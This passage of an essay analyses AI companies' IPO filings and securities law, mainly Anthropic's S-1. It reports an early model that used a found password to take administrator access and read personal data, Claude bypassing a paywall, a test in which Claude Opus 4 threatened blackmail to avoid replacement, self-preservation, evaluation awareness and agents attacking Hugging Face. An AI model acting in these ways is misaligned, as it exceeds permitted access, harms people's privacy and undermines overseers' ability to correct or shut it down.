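| Halted training | Some higher-risk training paused (August 2026) | Work on a new base model delayed by more than a month |
| Resources for safety | Not a usual subject of system cards | About 6% of research computing in one sample week |

#### What was new

The most informative additions concern the business. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights, and had warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. This resembles the hypothetical postponed launch that Item 303 would cover, and it suggests that securities law can make developers disclose safety information when a delay costs them money.

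Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. According to Eastern Eye's account of the September draft, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that the company devoted to AI research during a week in July. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety work, so the figure is weak evidence about its priorities over a year. It is still useful because analysts can ask for the same figure next year and see whether it has fallen.

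Anthropic also told investors that it might be unable to pay for a disaster. CBS News quotes its warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers have no reason to discuss insurance in a system card, but investors would want to know that the company would have to pay for a large enough accident from its own funds.

Anthropic first described such break-ins on 30 July, and Eastern Eye reported in September that the company had disclosed unauthorised access to real systems. Hindustan Times nevertheless wrote that Anthropic had not previously disclosed the break-ins. The filing may have added detail. In one case, an early version of a model trying to complete an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data.

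On Sunday 25 October, the day before its S-1 became public, Anthropic separately disclosed a small incident in which Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach voter counts from the state of Georgia. Nobody outside the company knows whether the timing was deliberate, but its lawyers would have preferred investors to have the information before the offering.

#### What was vaguer

The prospectus is less precise than the system cards about what particular models did in particular tests, which is where the system cards are strongest. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show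 how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. An investor who read in the prospectus that models could engage in "blackmail" would not learn the figure or how the test was designed.

The word "could" raises the problem of hypothetical risk factors, though accounts of the wording differ. Eastern Eye reported that the September draft described self-preserving behaviour as something that might develop as models improved. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the October version acknowledges some models have already shown it. If so, Anthropic protected itself as Microsoft did, by admitting that something has happened without describing any instance.

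The draft's phrase "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" is harder to defend, since Anthropic had measured that awareness a year earlier. Anthropic would answer that the measurements were public and therefore part of the total mix of information. That argument is good for investors who follow AI closely but weaker for others, and the Ninth Circuit refused to excuse Facebook on the basis of earlier publicity.

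Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a more specific warning than the company's S-1 filing. In September he warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and take over the whole internet in six to 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The closest risk in the filing, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", has no date. The filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

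#### What Anthropic left out

The filing did not identify the organisations or people affected by the break-ins. The press accounts contain no rates of harmful behaviour, failure rates for safeguards or results for individual models on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's June 2026 system card stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking biological or chemical weapons, though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Investors in a company whose main product is its models might well consider this finding important, especially if a regulator could restrict sales because of it.

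### The complaint that the filing plays down the danger

The strongest criticism comes from people who already took Anthropic's warnings seriously. thezvi objects that the filing raises existential risk only in the passive voice and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary technical problem. The sentence most newspapers quoted supports this objection. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized" or given a great deal of autonomy, but did not specify who would do these things or whether the systems would be its own.

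He also thinks Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He reads its business plan as depending on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. But Anthropic also warned them that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was a governance problem with possible consequences for society rather than an ordinary technology risk.

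A prospectus does not have to give a probability of disaster, and the press has not reported one in Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that when one Anthropic researcher quit in September over the danger, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. An opinion in the prospectus that sounded much more confident might be misleading under *Omnicare* if an investor could show that most of Anthropic's senior researchers held that colleague's view, but one employee's estimate would not be enough.

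Criticism of the risk factors should allow for the fact that lawyers write them to limit liability, and few other companies have told investors that their industry might cause human extinction. But the critics have a fair point about usefulness, because a reader who wants to know how dangerous Claude is would learn more from the latest system card than from the prospectus.

### SpaceX's prospectus

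SpaceX submitted its draft IPO filing confidentially on 1 April 2026 and published the filing on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Its 38 pages of risk factors also cover rockets and satellites, so they probably contain less about AI than Anthropic's 93 pages.

Satter, Wang and Dastin found a warning in the April draft that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's technology. The May filing listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which give raunchier answers with fewer safety filters, as sources of regulatory and reputational risk, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. By December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints over sexualised images.

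These passages are more concrete than most AI risk factors, since they name products and give an actual amount for the litigation reserve. But SpaceX, like Microsoft with its email hack, was specific about something the public already knew. Regulators were investigating the images, and anyone could use the modes.

SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on corporate governance, complained that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted financial information about xAI, including whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a fall in value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

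### Section 11 and the price of a false prospectus

Both companies wrote these documents subject to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act. It lets people who bought shares issued under a registration statement sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep it from being misleading. An investor does not have to prove scienter, and she usually does not have to prove that she read the document. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, unless it can show that she knew the truth when she bought.

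The directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Each had a financial reason to ask the company about failed safety tests before the sale. Such questioning may be the most thorough that a developer faces from outsiders other than regulators and safety researchers, though the answers stay private unless they lead to changes in the prospectus.

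Section 11 also covers pure omissions, which *Macquarie* held are not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b). If Anthropic knew in November of a test result that Item 105 or Item 303 required it to disclose, people who bought its shares could sue over the omission alone.

Damages are harder to obtain, because Section 11 caps the purchase price used to calculate a buyer's loss at the offering price. Suppose a company sells shares at $100, they rise to $120, and they fall to $105 when a hidden safety failure comes out. Even buyers who paid $120 would recover nothing. If the shares fell to $70, a buyer could claim up to $30 a share, less any part of the loss that the company proves had other causes, such as a fall in the whole market.

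She must also show that her particular shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2023 in *Slack v. Pirani*, where registered and unregistered shares had gone on sale at the same time. At most companies, insiders promise not to sell for 180 days, which delays that mixture. Anthropic let directors, officers and some employees sell a portion from the first day of trading, according to The Legal 500. People who bought from the underwriters should still be able to trace their shares, but those who bought on the Nasdaq may not.

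Section 11 requires the registration statement to be accurate only on the day it takes effect. Anthropic fixed its price on 18 November, so Section 11 does not cover a dangerous capability that its testers discover in December. Anthropic would disclose that, if at all, in its ordinary reports. Investors must also sue within a year of when they should have discovered the problem and within three years of the offering.

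### Who controls the votes

Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each, but their buyers cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company formed by the seven co-founders. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide an ordinary resolution. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's.

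The founders added this share during the SEC's review. The first draft left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors through another special share. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' control has no fixed end date. It begins to lapse only if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, which starts a 450-day transition.

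Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic warned that this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning helps safety campaigners because it gives the directors some legal room to publish a costly test result.

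Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A private company can send the statement to a few hundred investors, whereas anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic and receive it. The law doesn't require the statement to include test results, so it could be bland, but the ban on fraud also covers it. OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation since its 2025 restructuring and must send the same kind of statement to its private shareholders.

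Elon Musk controls SpaceX. According to its *S-1/A*, he elects a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he holds most of the votes of both share classes combined. SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts them from some governance requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

### Limits on lawsuits

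The state where a company incorporates affects how easily its shareholders can sue. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, which lets companies require that Section 11 cases be heard in federal court. Since 2025, Delaware also appears to prevent companies from forcing shareholders' securities claims into private arbitration. Investors can also sue a listed Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties if they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. They can do so even if the share price hasn't fallen, although the directors would have wide discretion in how they balance those duties.

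SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require a shareholder to own as much as 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's target valuation of $1.75 trillion, 3% would be $52.5 billion. The SEC announced in September 2025 that it would no longer hold up a public offering because a company's bylaws required investors to arbitrate their claims. Arbitration is usually confidential, so a company with such a bylaw could resolve a dispute about a hidden safety problem without creating court records like those through which the public learned of Google's Privacy Bug Memo.

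### When a new shareholder could file a proposal

Even if Rule 14a-8 survives, people who bought shares in these offerings won't be able to submit shareholder proposals immediately. An Anthropic buyer who paid the first day's opening price of $111.50 needed about 225 shares to qualify after one year, on about 19 November 2027. Buyers with smaller stakes must wait until 2028 or 2029.

The buyer may still qualify too late for the 2028 ballot because of the rule's 120-day deadline. If Anthropic publishes its first proxy statement in late April 2027, the deadline falls in late December, which gives her about five weeks to file. If it publishes before 18 March 2027, the deadline passes before she qualifies, and she has to wait for the 2029 meeting. SpaceX's first buyers reach one year of ownership in June 2027. Employees and funds that held voting shares before the listings may be able to file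 sooner.

If the founders opposed a request for safety results and every other share voted, the request would need about 10% of the outside votes to pass the 5% threshold for resubmission in its first year, about 30% to pass the second threshold and slightly more than half to pass the third. These thresholds would be easier to reach than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a larger share of the votes. The founders might also support a request that fits their stated mission, in which case it would pass immediately.

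### OpenAI's draft

OpenAI gave the SEC a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026 and could list in the first half of 2027. Buying its shares would give investors little control, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. A campaign against a director would probably fail unless the listing changed that arrangement.

The drafts could be more valuable to outsiders than the votes. If OpenAI goes ahead with its listing, it will have to publish them, as Anthropic did. The first draft dates from June, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so readers could compare how the company described the risk of runaway agents before the attack and afterwards, when Section 11 liability was approaching. If OpenAI abandons the listing, the public will probably never see the drafts.
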